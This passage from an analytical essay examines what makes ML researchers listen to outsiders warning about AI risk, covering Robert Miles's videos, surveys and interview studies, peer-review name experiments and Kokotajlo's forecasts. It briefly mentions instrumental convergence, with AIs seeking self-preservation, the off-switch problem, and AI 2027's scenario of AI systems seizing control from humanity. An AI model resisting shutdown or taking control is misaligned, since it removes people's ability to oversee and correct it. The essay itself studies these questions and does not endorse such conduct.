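In a tiny grid world, this method gave a 99.99 percent probability of agency to a path towards the goal's old position, and about 7 percent to a path that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impossible as systems get larger, so nobody could use it on a language model.

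The CoinRun result has held up. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, replicated it and found that training with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an agent that generalised correctly after training only on coins at the right. The agent kept learning in the new levels, but without any information about rewards there.

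Miles's title slightly overstates the result. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, since an agent can have learned to run right without searching for anything. Their agents also didn't deceive anyone. The "we" in the title were right about a narrower claim, that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal. But ML researchers could reproduce this result because the team published its code, and the argument had been around for years without a demonstration like it.

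### What it takes to explain a paper

To explain the CoinRun paper well, Miles had to understand why running past a coin differs from falling into a pit, and why moving the coin tests something that ordinary test levels don't. That took interactional expertise. Lee Sharkey, who thought of the demonstration, and the three others who set up and trained the agent with him needed contributory expertise to run the experiment. Miles could report that the actor and critic disagreed, but he wouldn't have discovered it by reading.

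Miles seems to have acquired his expertise from practitioners, much as Collins did. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's assessment, says Miles often talked to researchers at places like DeepMind and MIRI about which concepts needed better explanations. Habryka found the videos simple and accurate. But he belonged to the community that already worried about AI, so we can't infer from his approval what a sceptical ML researcher would have thought.

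A specialist who knows a paper can check whether Miles explained it correctly and, if he did, come to trust him as a reader of papers. But the same specialist could have read the paper instead, which makes Miles partly replaceable. He apparently recognised this, since he told Byford that his channel was aimed "a bit more at the general public" and recommended the Alignment Newsletter to people interested in machine learning.

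### Who came in through the videos

Habryka wrote in 2020 that he wouldn't be surprised if more than 15 percent of people who had discovered AI alignment in the previous year found it through Miles's channel. This is the most specific estimate of Miles's influence, but Habryka was guessing from view counts and said he was very unsure how much engagement they represented.

Surveys provide little evidence of the videos' effect. The organiser of one survey of people who wanted to get into AI safety estimated, based on when the answers arrived, that half the respondents came from Miles's audience. Presumably many answers came in soon after Miles mentioned the survey. The estimate shows that he could direct interested people to a survey, but it doesn't show what share of the field he had brought in.

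In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, working with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, tried to measure what such videos achieve for their cost. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, calculate "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" as

$$\text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m.$$

$Q_a$ is how much the audience matters, $Q_f$ is how well the video conveys its message, and $Q_m$ is how far the person doing the calculation agrees with that message. They then divide by the cost in dollars.

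For Miles, they estimated 31.6 million minutes of viewing and a cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality. By comparison, a dollar would pay someone on the world's average income to watch for about 10 minutes. Miles's grants came to about $300,000 over three years, so they assumed a cost of $100,000 a year for ten years. For the viewing time, they assumed that viewers watched a third of each video.

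The quality weights are even less reliable. The average Miles video has a $Q_f$ of 1 by definition, because they chose it as the standard for everyone else. They gave his audience a $Q_a$ of 12, against 4 for Rational Animations, a channel with more views, because nearly everyone they asked named him first among AI safety video makers, and a few said they worked in the field partly because of him. Abramovitch later said they had asked about 50 people, mostly at gatherings in San Francisco, and that Miles had influenced the careers of three.

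Another video maker, whom they had rated low, replied that people named Miles first because he was there first. He also said they had underestimated the time people spent watching his own videos by a factor of ten. He had an obvious stake in the ranking, but he was right that fame isn't the same as a valuable audience. The study can help a donor who shares its assumptions choose between channels, but it can't show whether anyone changed their mind or whether the three people would have found the field some other way.

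The numbers may also understate his influence. Miles told Clearer Thinking that people tend to cite the most respectable source they can get away with, so they mention the book when they watched a video about it. A professor who first met the off-switch problem on Computerphile may well cite a paper instead. This is plausible, but it is also a convenient explanation for why there is so little evidence of videos influencing professors.

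Miles said the channel was "not exactly a dead end", but he worried that people watched, enjoyed it and went on with their lives. So in 2021 he started a Discord server, at first for about 100 of his donors, with a bot called Stampy that collected questions from YouTube comments. Members wrote answers, and Stampy posted those that enough other members approved. A member's vote counted for more if others had approved that member's own answers. Some members started projects together. These projects are better evidence than view counts that the videos led to work, though Miles doesn't say what they were.

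All of this concerns newcomers. A computer science student who watched Computerphile in 2017 could easily have been publishing ML papers by 2023, and Pour says that many of the people Miles taught now do technical research, advocacy or policy work. Pour gives no names or numbers, but his claim fits what the people in San Francisco said. Miles may therefore have influenced who became a researcher, even if he persuaded few people who already were.

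There is almost no evidence that Miles's videos influenced researchers who were already established. Shah made the newsletter podcast with him but already worked on alignment. In a survey of AI experts published in early 2025, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Miles had explained it in a video years before, but the survey doesn't show how the video affected the experts who had seen it.

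### Recruiting for reach

By 2026 AI safety groups were paying for a different kind of video from Miles's. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of what they made was about AI's effects on society. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most of them were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, and one had previously made videos about books. The organisers were paying to reach audiences that Miles had never reached. One fellow's viewers were about 70 percent women, many of them from the African diaspora.

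Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who spoke at the fellowship's closing event, warned the creators that ordinary people don't talk about mesa-optimisers, which Miles had made a whole video about. Another speaker, Drew Spartz, described a video that did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in an Anthropic paper. The video then got 10 million views, far more than anything on Miles's channel. Spartz had read the paper, but an ML researcher would probably have trusted him more before he changed the title.

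A presenter also doesn't need to be convinced of AI risk to reach a large audience. Hank Green's science channel made a video sponsored by ControlAI that got 1.8 million views, though Green says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

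## Who persuades ML researchers, according to the studies?

Since 2022, a few people have presented ML researchers with arguments about AI risk and recorded their reactions. The researchers tended to prefer technical, unalarming material by other researchers, but it is much less clear whether they were responding to the author or the content. Better evidence on the effect of an author's name comes from peer review experiments, in which reviewers judged the same work with and without the name, though these experiments weren't about AI risk.

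### What conference authors liked to read

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave eight short introductions to AI safety to about 28 randomly selected researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. Everyone went through all eight introductions, about three and a half hours of material, in the same order. They rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table lists the pieces from best to worst received.

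| Author | Background | Form | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | ML professor | Blog posts | 3rd |
| Vael Gates | Ran the study, not an ML researcher | Recorded talk | 7th |
| Sam Bowman | Professor working on language models | Essay | 2nd |
| John Schulman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Forum post | 8th |
| Stuart Russell | Computer science professor, co-author of a leading AI textbook | Short essay | 1st |
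| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI | Recorded talk | 6th |
| Ajeya Cotra | Analyst at Open Philanthropy | Essay | 5th |
| Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher at Open Philanthropy | Recorded talk | 4th |

These results seem at first to support the idea that ML researchers listen to other ML researchers. Technical AI researchers made four of the five best-received pieces, and people outside the field made the bottom two. Some participants also asked to hear from AI researchers. Others complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence.

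Two of the eight don't fit. Christiano had done influential machine learning research, and he came sixth. Gates, who had not, came second. The mean liking score was 5.4 for Gates's talk and 5.7 for Steinhardt's posts, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader of the study worked out that

$$t = \frac{5.7 - 5.4}{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2}} \approx 1.06,$$

which means that a gap at least this large would turn up about 29 percent of the time if the two were equally well liked. (The same people rated both, so a test that compared each person's two scores would have been better.) Participants knew that Gates was running the survey, and some may have been polite, though Gates says they were quite willing to criticise.

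The pieces also made different claims. Steinhardt's posts argue mainly that AI systems gain qualitatively new abilities as they grow, and they barely mention alignment. Cotra and Carlsmith argue most directly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Participants who found that conclusion absurd would probably have rated these pieces lower regardless of who wrote them. Gates's talk is again an exception. It is about risk throughout, but it reports what other ML researchers think of the arguments, and participants may have enjoyed hearing their colleagues' views, even secondhand.

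This is harder to work out because every participant saw the materials in the same order. Carlsmith's talk was the first to argue at length that AI could cause a catastrophe, so people would have brought any resistance to that idea to his talk before Cotra's essay. Starting half the participants with Carlsmith would have shown whether the order mattered.

Gates and Burns didn't ask whether a piece had changed anyone's mind, which is the study's most important gap. A writer can score well on liking and agreement by telling people what they already believe, so Steinhardt's posts might have won without making any reader more worried about AI.

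### What people took from conversations

Gates had already come closer to testing persuasion. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 ML researchers and put two arguments to them. Nearly all of the researchers had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The first argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, which Miles's tea robot illustrates, was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off.

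Fifty-five people accepted the argument about designers' intentions at some point in the interview and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. Some expected researchers to solve the problem in the normal course of building AI, or thought testing would catch it. Others pointed out that people have conflicting goals too. These objections are to the argument itself, so a more distinguished interviewer would presumably have heard them as well.

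Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Forty-two of them, or 51 percent, said this single conversation with someone from outside the field had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve, or 15 percent, said it had led them to do something new in their work.

The 51 percent figure is weaker evidence of persuasion than it sounds, though, because Gates didn't ask what the effect was. Of the people who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 45 percent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of the rest. Some of the rest may have accepted the argument later, but others may just have learned that the subject exists, since only 41 percent of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment before. The interviewees were also replying to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group.

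Interviewees' stated interest in alignment research was a poor predictor of what they later did. Thirteen showed some interest, usually on condition that they could learn more or find a specific enough problem. None of the 11 who answered the follow-up had done anything new. All 12 people who did report something new had either said no to working on alignment or not answered that question.

Gates later founded a nonprofit, Arkose, to hold such conversations on a larger scale. By June 2025, Arkose had spoken with 311 ML professionals, and 78 percent of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 percent gave feedback, so those who reported an acceleration make up about 41 percent of everyone who had a call. For most, the acceleration was small. In Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved*, 62 percent of the first 86 people to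 answer the question thought the call had saved them up to three months. Three people reported a significant change of direction.

Only 2.3 percent of the people Arkose wrote to responded, and those who did were probably unusually open to the subject. All such studies have this problem, because researchers who strongly dislike the topic don't book a call about it. A messenger's standing might make the most difference to those researchers.

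*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, many of them at poster sessions. Most were with other PhD students, because Marius Hobbhahn was a PhD student in Tübingen talking to the people around him. He kept no systematic record, so his findings are impressions.

He found people more open than he had expected. They took him less seriously when he began with extinction, and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see why a neural network does what it does. They tended to ignore blog posts and take papers seriously, even papers that no journal or conference had reviewed. That suggests the format worked partly as a sign of who was writing, since anyone can post an unreviewed paper but writing a convincing one takes some knowledge of how the field writes.

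Hobbhahn says that explaining in detail how deep learning could go wrong, as Cotra does, usually worked well in his conversations. Gates and Burns's participants put Cotra's essay second from the bottom. If both are right, the same argument may be more persuasive from a fellow ML student who can answer questions than from an analyst's essay. But the contrast is only weak evidence for this, because Hobbhahn was judging his own conversations, he could adapt to each listener, and his listeners were younger on the whole than most conference speakers.

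The two studies also differ on senior researchers. Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though he spoke to only a handful of professors. Among Gates's interviewees, those who accepted the arguments tended to have more highly cited work and to be at better-ranked universities than those who didn't. Gates's team looked at many such correlations, so some could be due to chance. Still, these results don't support the view that eminent researchers are especially hard to persuade.

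Hobbhahn noticed that these conversations became easier over the years. He suggests that his pitch may have improved and that people may have trusted him more once he was a PhD student. AI systems had also become more capable, so the danger was easier to imagine. He couldn't separate these factors, and much the same ones make it hard to compare Leahy's reception with Yudkowsky's.

### Testing arguments on 111 experts

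*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the only study of ML researchers that assigned arguments at random and measured beliefs before and after. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took the survey. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts, and then rated the statements again.

The first text was by Russell, the textbook author, and the second was an old warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. The fourth, which Field used as a baseline, was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention extinction.

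Readers' answers shifted slightly towards concern, but none of the four texts had an effect larger than chance could explain. Readers found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. That fits the idea that a respected researcher gets a better reception, but his text also differed from the others in its argument and tone. Random assignment made the groups of readers comparable, but it could not separate the effect of his reputation from the effects of those differences.

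The survey was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading to the last part, or about 22 per text, and answers to the statements varied by a little over one point on the five-point scale. With so few people, comparing two groups' final answers would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more, which would be a very large change for five minutes' reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but still not enough to detect a small effect.

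Some written comments suggest what put people off. One participant dismissed the text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, and said that anyone with "a scientific brain" knows you can't. Gwern's case for scaling had depended on this kind of extrapolation. The graphs turned out to be a good guide, but evidently not every researcher came to trust the method.

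Field thinks much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because participants who knew more alignment concepts worried more. In the body of his paper, 21 percent of participants knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. More than a third therefore knew at least a little about it, so the abstract's figure of 21 percent for those who had heard of it is too low.

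Respondents who knew the idea tended to be less confident that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, but the correlation was only −0.30, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. About 9 percent of the sample were AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry about the risk, so they may account for part of the correlation.

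Wording seems to have mattered as well. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, but ML researchers can appear worried or unworried depending on which statement a study includes.

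### The same paper under a different name

To measure how an author's name affects readers, researchers need to keep the text the same and change only the name. Nobody seems to have done this with an argument about AI risk. The cleanest example with research papers comes from finance. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had written a paper with Sabiou Inoua, a junior researcher at the same university, so a journal could truthfully present either of them as the corresponding author. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports how reviewers responded when the journal sent them the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name, or no name.

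| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection | Reviewers who recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua, with 42 citations | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith, with 54,000 citations | 23% | 59% |

These figures come from 313 reviewers who had agreed to read the paper before they saw any name. Those who saw Smith's name also considered the information newer and the conclusions better supported by the data. Every copy contained the same evidence, so the name seems to have affected how they read it.

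A separate part of the experiment tested whether naming an author in the journal's invitation affected people's willingness to review the paper. Among those who answered, 39 percent agreed when the email named Smith, 31 percent when it named nobody, and 29 percent when it named Inoua. The last two figures are too close to tell apart. Naming the unknown author therefore had little effect on whether people would read the paper, though it considerably affected their opinion of it.

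This partly supports Gwern's theory that a pseudonym helps because strangers can't categorise the writer. Hiding Inoua's name didn't clearly attract more reviewers, but those who read the paper judged it more favourably. The comparison isn't exact, because reviewers who see no name know the journal has hidden it, whereas readers who see an unfamiliar pseudonym may just think the writer is nobody in particular.

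Reviewers who had seen Inoua's name in the invitation and agreed to review the paper were milder than those who first saw it on the paper. Once Huber and colleagues allowed for this, the disadvantage of being unknown was no longer statistically significant. People who choose to read an unknown author are presumably more sympathetic than average. The same is probably true of people who choose to watch Miles or read Gwern, so outsiders may overestimate how sympathetic the field is if they judge it by the researchers who seek them out.

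A Nobel laureate is an extreme case, and that study used a single paper from another field. Computer scientists have run a broader test on their own papers. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a conference on web search and data mining, where each paper went to four reviewers, two of whom could see who had written it. Seeing a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable review by an estimated 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company by 2.10. A paper with a 50 percent chance of a favourable review would have a 62 percent chance if the reviewer could see that it had a famous author, and 68 percent if it came from a top company.

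Reviewers bid on papers, and those who saw authors' names favoured papers from top institutions, so the two groups reviewed somewhat different papers. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023) also mentions published doubts about the experiment's methods, though it lists other studies that found similar biases.

The evidence from machine learning itself is less dramatic. ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018, and Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, compared its reviews before and after. Scores fell for the third of papers with the most cited authors, but didn't change significantly for the others. The prestigious papers were still accepted about as often as before, because many had scored well above the acceptance threshold. This suggests that fame had raised scores, but there was no clear sign that obscurity had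 lowered them. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, though, and reviewers could still look up many papers online. Nearly half of the 2018 submissions that Sun and colleagues could date had appeared there before the conference made its decisions.

Unlike even obscure ICLR authors, most people who warn about AI have never written an ML paper, so reviewers may treat them differently. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) cites research concluding that visible names bias reviewers against people who don't yet belong to their research community. This bias would apply to Leahy in 2019 as well as to MIRI's staff, so it can't by itself explain why he fared better.

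An author's institution may matter less than people suppose. For *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021), 4,147 scientists in six fields, none of them computer science, each rated an abstract. Everyone in a field read the same abstract, attributed to either a more or a less prestigious university or country. Averaged over the six fields, any difference in ratings was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20. Survey ratings have no consequences, and Nielsen and colleagues grant that the effect could be larger in real reviewing. *The present and future of peer review*, an overview of such research, describes these biases as highly sensitive to context, which seems the safest reading of these mixed results.

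None of this shows that reviewers reward technical competence. Smith's name brings to mind a prize, thousands of citations and decades of good work, so reviewers may have trusted his skill or deferred to his fame. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Reviewers were also judging whether a paper deserved publication, which is a much smaller step than accepting that AI might kill everyone.

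### An experiment that would separate them

In the simplest model, a reader's rating of a text is a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{content} + \text{format} + \text{messenger}.$$

Each of Gates and Burns's eight pieces had its own content, its own format and its own author. They could observe eight totals, but nothing in the data reveals how much of a total came from which part. If two groups read the same text in the same format under different names, content and format cancel:

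$$\text{rating}_A - \text{rating}_B = \text{messenger}_A - \text{messenger}_B.$$

Swapping names on an essay would be dishonest unless the experimenters could do it truthfully, as the finance journal did. Suppose an ML professor and a little-known engineer with no doctorate really wrote an essay on AI risk together, and the engineer had trained an open model that other researchers use. Experimenters could then show it to four groups, with these descriptions:

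- no author
- the professor, with their post
- the engineer, as someone who writes about AI risk
- the engineer, as the person who trained the model

All the descriptions are true. The third and fourth are of the same engineer and differ only in whether they include what the engineer has built, so comparing them would isolate the effect of visible competence. Comparing the fourth with the second would show whether visible competence can replace a professorship.

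The experimenters should also vary the essay's content and format. One version could end with extinction and another with a company losing control of its software in an ordinary way. Half the readers could get the essay laid out as a paper and half as a blog post. The messenger may matter more for some versions than others, in which case simply adding up the separate effects would give the wrong result. For example, readers might accept an engineer's word on why neural networks fail in strange ways, but not on whether those networks will end civilisation.

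The main outcome should be beliefs, measured before the reading, right after it, and six months later. A further group should read something unrelated. It would also help to record what people do, such as whether they open a technical paper offered at the end.

The obstacle is finding enough readers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

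$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

people. For a modest difference of 0.3, that is about 175 per group, or 700 for the four descriptions. If a tenth of the people invited take part and a fifth of those drop out, as roughly happened to Field, the experimenters would have to invite nearly 9,000 researchers. The large ML conferences have enough authors for that. Finding out whether the messenger matters more for extinction than for milder claims would take about four times as many people, if that difference were also 0.3. An effect as large as the one Smith's name had would need far fewer.

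Even a perfect version of the experiment would miss some effects of competence. People who have trained models tend to know which objections other ML researchers will raise, and they can give examples from systems their readers use. Their skill improves what they write, and an experiment that gives every group the same text deliberately removes that advantage. A line of biography in a five-minute survey is also a weak substitute for knowing someone. The people who followed Leahy to Conjecture had worked with him for a year or more.

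## What does shown competence do that argument does not?

Nobody has run the experiment with the professor and the engineer, so for now we have to infer the effect of shown competence from cases. It could get researchers to listen to an outsider in at least four ways, and each implies a different prediction.

| How competence could help | What we should then see |
|---|---|
| It is a signal that is hard to fake | People with no use for the work still listen, but less so once the feat becomes easy |
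| Useful work gives researchers a reason for contact | People who use the work listen, however easy it was to make |
| Correct forecasts build a record | People listen only after the dates have passed, and mainly to further forecasts |
| Shared practice lets an outsider answer technical objections | The outsider does well in conversation, even with someone who has never heard of them |

A good open model is hard to build and useful to others, and building one teaches people the field's practice. EleutherAI's work combined all three, so it is weak evidence about which of them earns standing among researchers. Cases with only one or two of them are more helpful.

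### Waiting for something impressive

By the time of his interview with staff of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky (2011) already agreed that badly designed AI could end humanity. Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, had also seen few decisive rebuttals of the institute's arguments. But he suspected that this was because the people best placed to rebut them were ignoring the institute.

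He wanted to see "impressive" achievements, meaning things that many people had tried and few had managed, such as patents, publications or a successful product. He didn't think the institute's mission required any of these, but he reasoned that people with rare insight ought to be able to turn some of it into achievements that others could recognise.

Karnofsky said he knew very little about AI research, and a patent from the staff would have been useful to him only as a signal of their competence. He would even have accepted such a signal secondhand. The staff told him that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and hadn't found one. Karnofsky answered that a conversation with Tallinn might influence him, although building Skype has little to do with superintelligence.

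The staff thought Karnofsky's position was fair for an outsider. They said Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language called Flare that might have impressed people, but he had decided it was the wrong problem. They were more reluctant to publish anything useful for building general AI, because it could help someone build a dangerous version first. Karnofsky suggested that they prove themselves in benign areas, such as speech recognition and translation.

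Even translation research turned out to help people build more powerful AI. In 2017 a team at Google tested a new network design, the transformer, mainly on translation, and OpenAI later used it to build GPT-2 and GPT-3. Outsiders who fear powerful AI therefore face an awkward choice, because the most convincing proof of their skill may also help other people build it. EleutherAI accepted that risk, while MIRI mostly refused to.

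Karnofsky repeated his complaint in 2012, writing in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* that the institute could have tested itself by aiming for "objectively impressive accomplishments" but had passed up chances to do so. The institute's new director conceded that Karnofsky was right about its past organisational competence.

A commenter on the full essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, went further, suggesting that because the institute had apparently ignored basic books on how to run a nonprofit, it might also be ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another wondered whether its staff reasoned any better than somebody who had kept a small business going for five years. Poor administration is weak evidence about alignment theory. But anyone who counts success elsewhere in someone's favour has to count failure too, and these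 commenters were making the same kind of inference as Karnofsky.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how strong such a signal could be. Suppose a reader gives an unknown outsider a 5 percent chance of being worth hearing. The odds are then 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. New evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence would be from a sound thinker than from a crank:

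$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{crank})}$$

All the numbers below are invented.

| What the reader sees | Question | Ratio | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible argument | Is this person worth hearing? | 2 | $2/(2+19) \approx 10\%$ |
| A working model | Is this person worth hearing? | 50 | $50/(50+19) \approx 72\%$ |
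| The same model | Is this person a sound forecaster of risk? | 3 | $3/(3+19) \approx 14\%$ |

A plausible argument is weak evidence of competence because cranks write them too, especially on subjects where nobody can check the conclusion. A working model is stronger evidence because few cranks can train one.

The last row also starts from 5 percent, but it is about whether someone has good judgement about risk. Someone who has trained a model probably knows more than most people about how training goes wrong, so the model is some evidence of good judgement. But many people train models for a living and think the risk of extinction is negligible. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could kill everyone, and LeCun thinks they are wrong. An onlooker can't use technical skill, even at that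 level, to decide which of them to believe, so carry-over can be weak even if readers reason well.

The ratio falls as the feat gets easier. If a quarter of sound outsiders and one crank in 200 could train a particular model, the ratio is 50. If better tools let a tenth of cranks do it too, the ratio drops to 2.5, and the reader's trust reaches only about 12 percent. Few people outside the big companies could copy GPT-2 in 2019, but it has since become a common exercise, so an undergraduate who did it today would impress far fewer people than Leahy did.

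An outsider can't multiply the odds by 50 again by training a second model, because someone who has trained one can probably train another. To raise trust in their views on risk much further, they would need a different kind of evidence.

Still, a 14 percent chance that a writer is a sound judge of catastrophe may be enough reason for a researcher to spend perhaps an hour reading their essay, though agreeing with it would require much stronger grounds.

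### Chris Olah's diagrams

Chris Olah, one of the advisers who assessed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016, has no degree. He left university to support an acquaintance whom the Canadian police had wrongly accused of making bombs. In 2012 he received a Thiel Fellowship, which gave people under 20 money to pursue their own projects, and he spent about a year on 3D printers. Karnofsky told him that the printer work didn't seem valuable but was a great way to develop skills.

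Olah then moved into machine learning, and his account of how he got in best fits the idea of useful work. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he says many of his early contributions were helpful illustrations of complicated ideas. A clear diagram of a neural network saves researchers time even if it was easy to draw. He says he wasn't an exceptional artist or exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but for a while he may have been the best in the world at combining the two.

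He also approached people carefully. He once spent a week on an email to Bengio asking to become a doctoral student, and Bengio accepted him, though he didn't go. He visited research groups and gave talks on results he calls "very modestly interesting". After he spoke at Google, Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, offered him an internship, which lasted two years.

Olah had help besides his diagrams. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, treated Olah like one of his graduate students for six months or a year. The field was also much smaller then and growing fast. Olah thinks the approval that came with his $100,000 fellowship mattered more than the money, because the adults in his life became supportive once somebody had paid him. Third parties had therefore vouched for him before most researchers saw his work, so we can't tell how far the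 diagrams alone would have taken him.

He went on to lead interpretability research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He helped develop feature visualisation, which makes pictures that show what a part of a network responds to. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it isn't penalised for doing so. He was already working at Google when it came out, so the paper's reception is weak evidence of how researchers treat outsiders.

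Olah studies neural networks partly for safety, but he is also amazed that they can do things no programmer knows how to code. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compares them to an alien organism that everybody would rush to examine. A researcher who shares only his curiosity can still use his methods. Olah's standing is probably the most secure of any outsider's in this comparison, but it doesn't show that people who use his work accept his concerns about safety.

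### Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation rests much more on his forecasting record. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described how AI might develop up to 2026. He started from the present and wrote down what seemed most likely to happen next, one year at a time, whereas most stories about the future start from an ending and work back.

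He expected companies to turn models that predict text into chatbots, then let them write notes to themselves before answering. He thought that by 2025, making models bigger would no longer be exciting, and developers would combine them into "bureaucracies" that ran for longer. These predictions resemble what people now call reasoning models and agents. He also foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

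*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years. Nineteen were completely right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. Accuracy fell over time, from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024.

The grader spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo on his next scenario. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building", were too vague to be proved wrong. Still, the technical predictions seemed to do better than those about society, and they tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do.

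Kokotajlo reviewed his own forecast in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He had also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political worlds, and agreed that this basically hadn't happened. But he added that propaganda might be as powerful as he had said without anyone noticing, which makes it hard to count this prediction as a miss. He also cited his prediction of no self-driving cars as evidence that he hadn't been too bullish, although Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars.

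In 2025 Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they can take control from humanity. Its summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things the scenario is based on. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opens with Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and says he "got it all right", before listing exceptions. So he and his colleagues clearly expected their forecasting record to make people listen to them.

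Clara Collier, of the magazine *Asterisk*, had thought that parts of *AI 2027* read like science fiction, and she still finds its second half implausible. But the accuracy of Kokotajlo's earlier forecast made her nervous about dismissing *AI 2027*. When she asked him how much that accuracy should change her view, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He explained that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier forecast but depends on more changes in technology.

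This answer is sensible, but Collier is a journalist, and neither she nor Kokotajlo reports that the record swayed ML researchers. The summary also cites his experience at OpenAI, which would have attracted attention anyway.

Luck is another problem. Suppose that 100 people had written detailed forecasts in 2021 and that each had a 5 percent chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is

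$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%,$$

and that is the person everyone would be interviewing in 2026. These numbers are invented too, and far fewer people wrote anything so detailed, so luck is probably not the main explanation. Some of what now looks prescient may also have been the ordinary view among the few people who followed language models closely.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gathered direct evidence on whether good forecasters agree about catastrophe. It had 169 people forecast both near-term events and the chances of catastrophe. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters" who had done unusually well on earlier questions.

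The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that accuracy on these questions didn't correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

The most accurate participants were not noticeably more or less worried than the rest. A good record may still help in judging long-term risk, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about slow trends, and so tested something rather different from what Kokotajlo did. But a reader who trusts him on extinction because he foresaw agents should know that other people with good records disagree with him.

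### What AIDS activists learned

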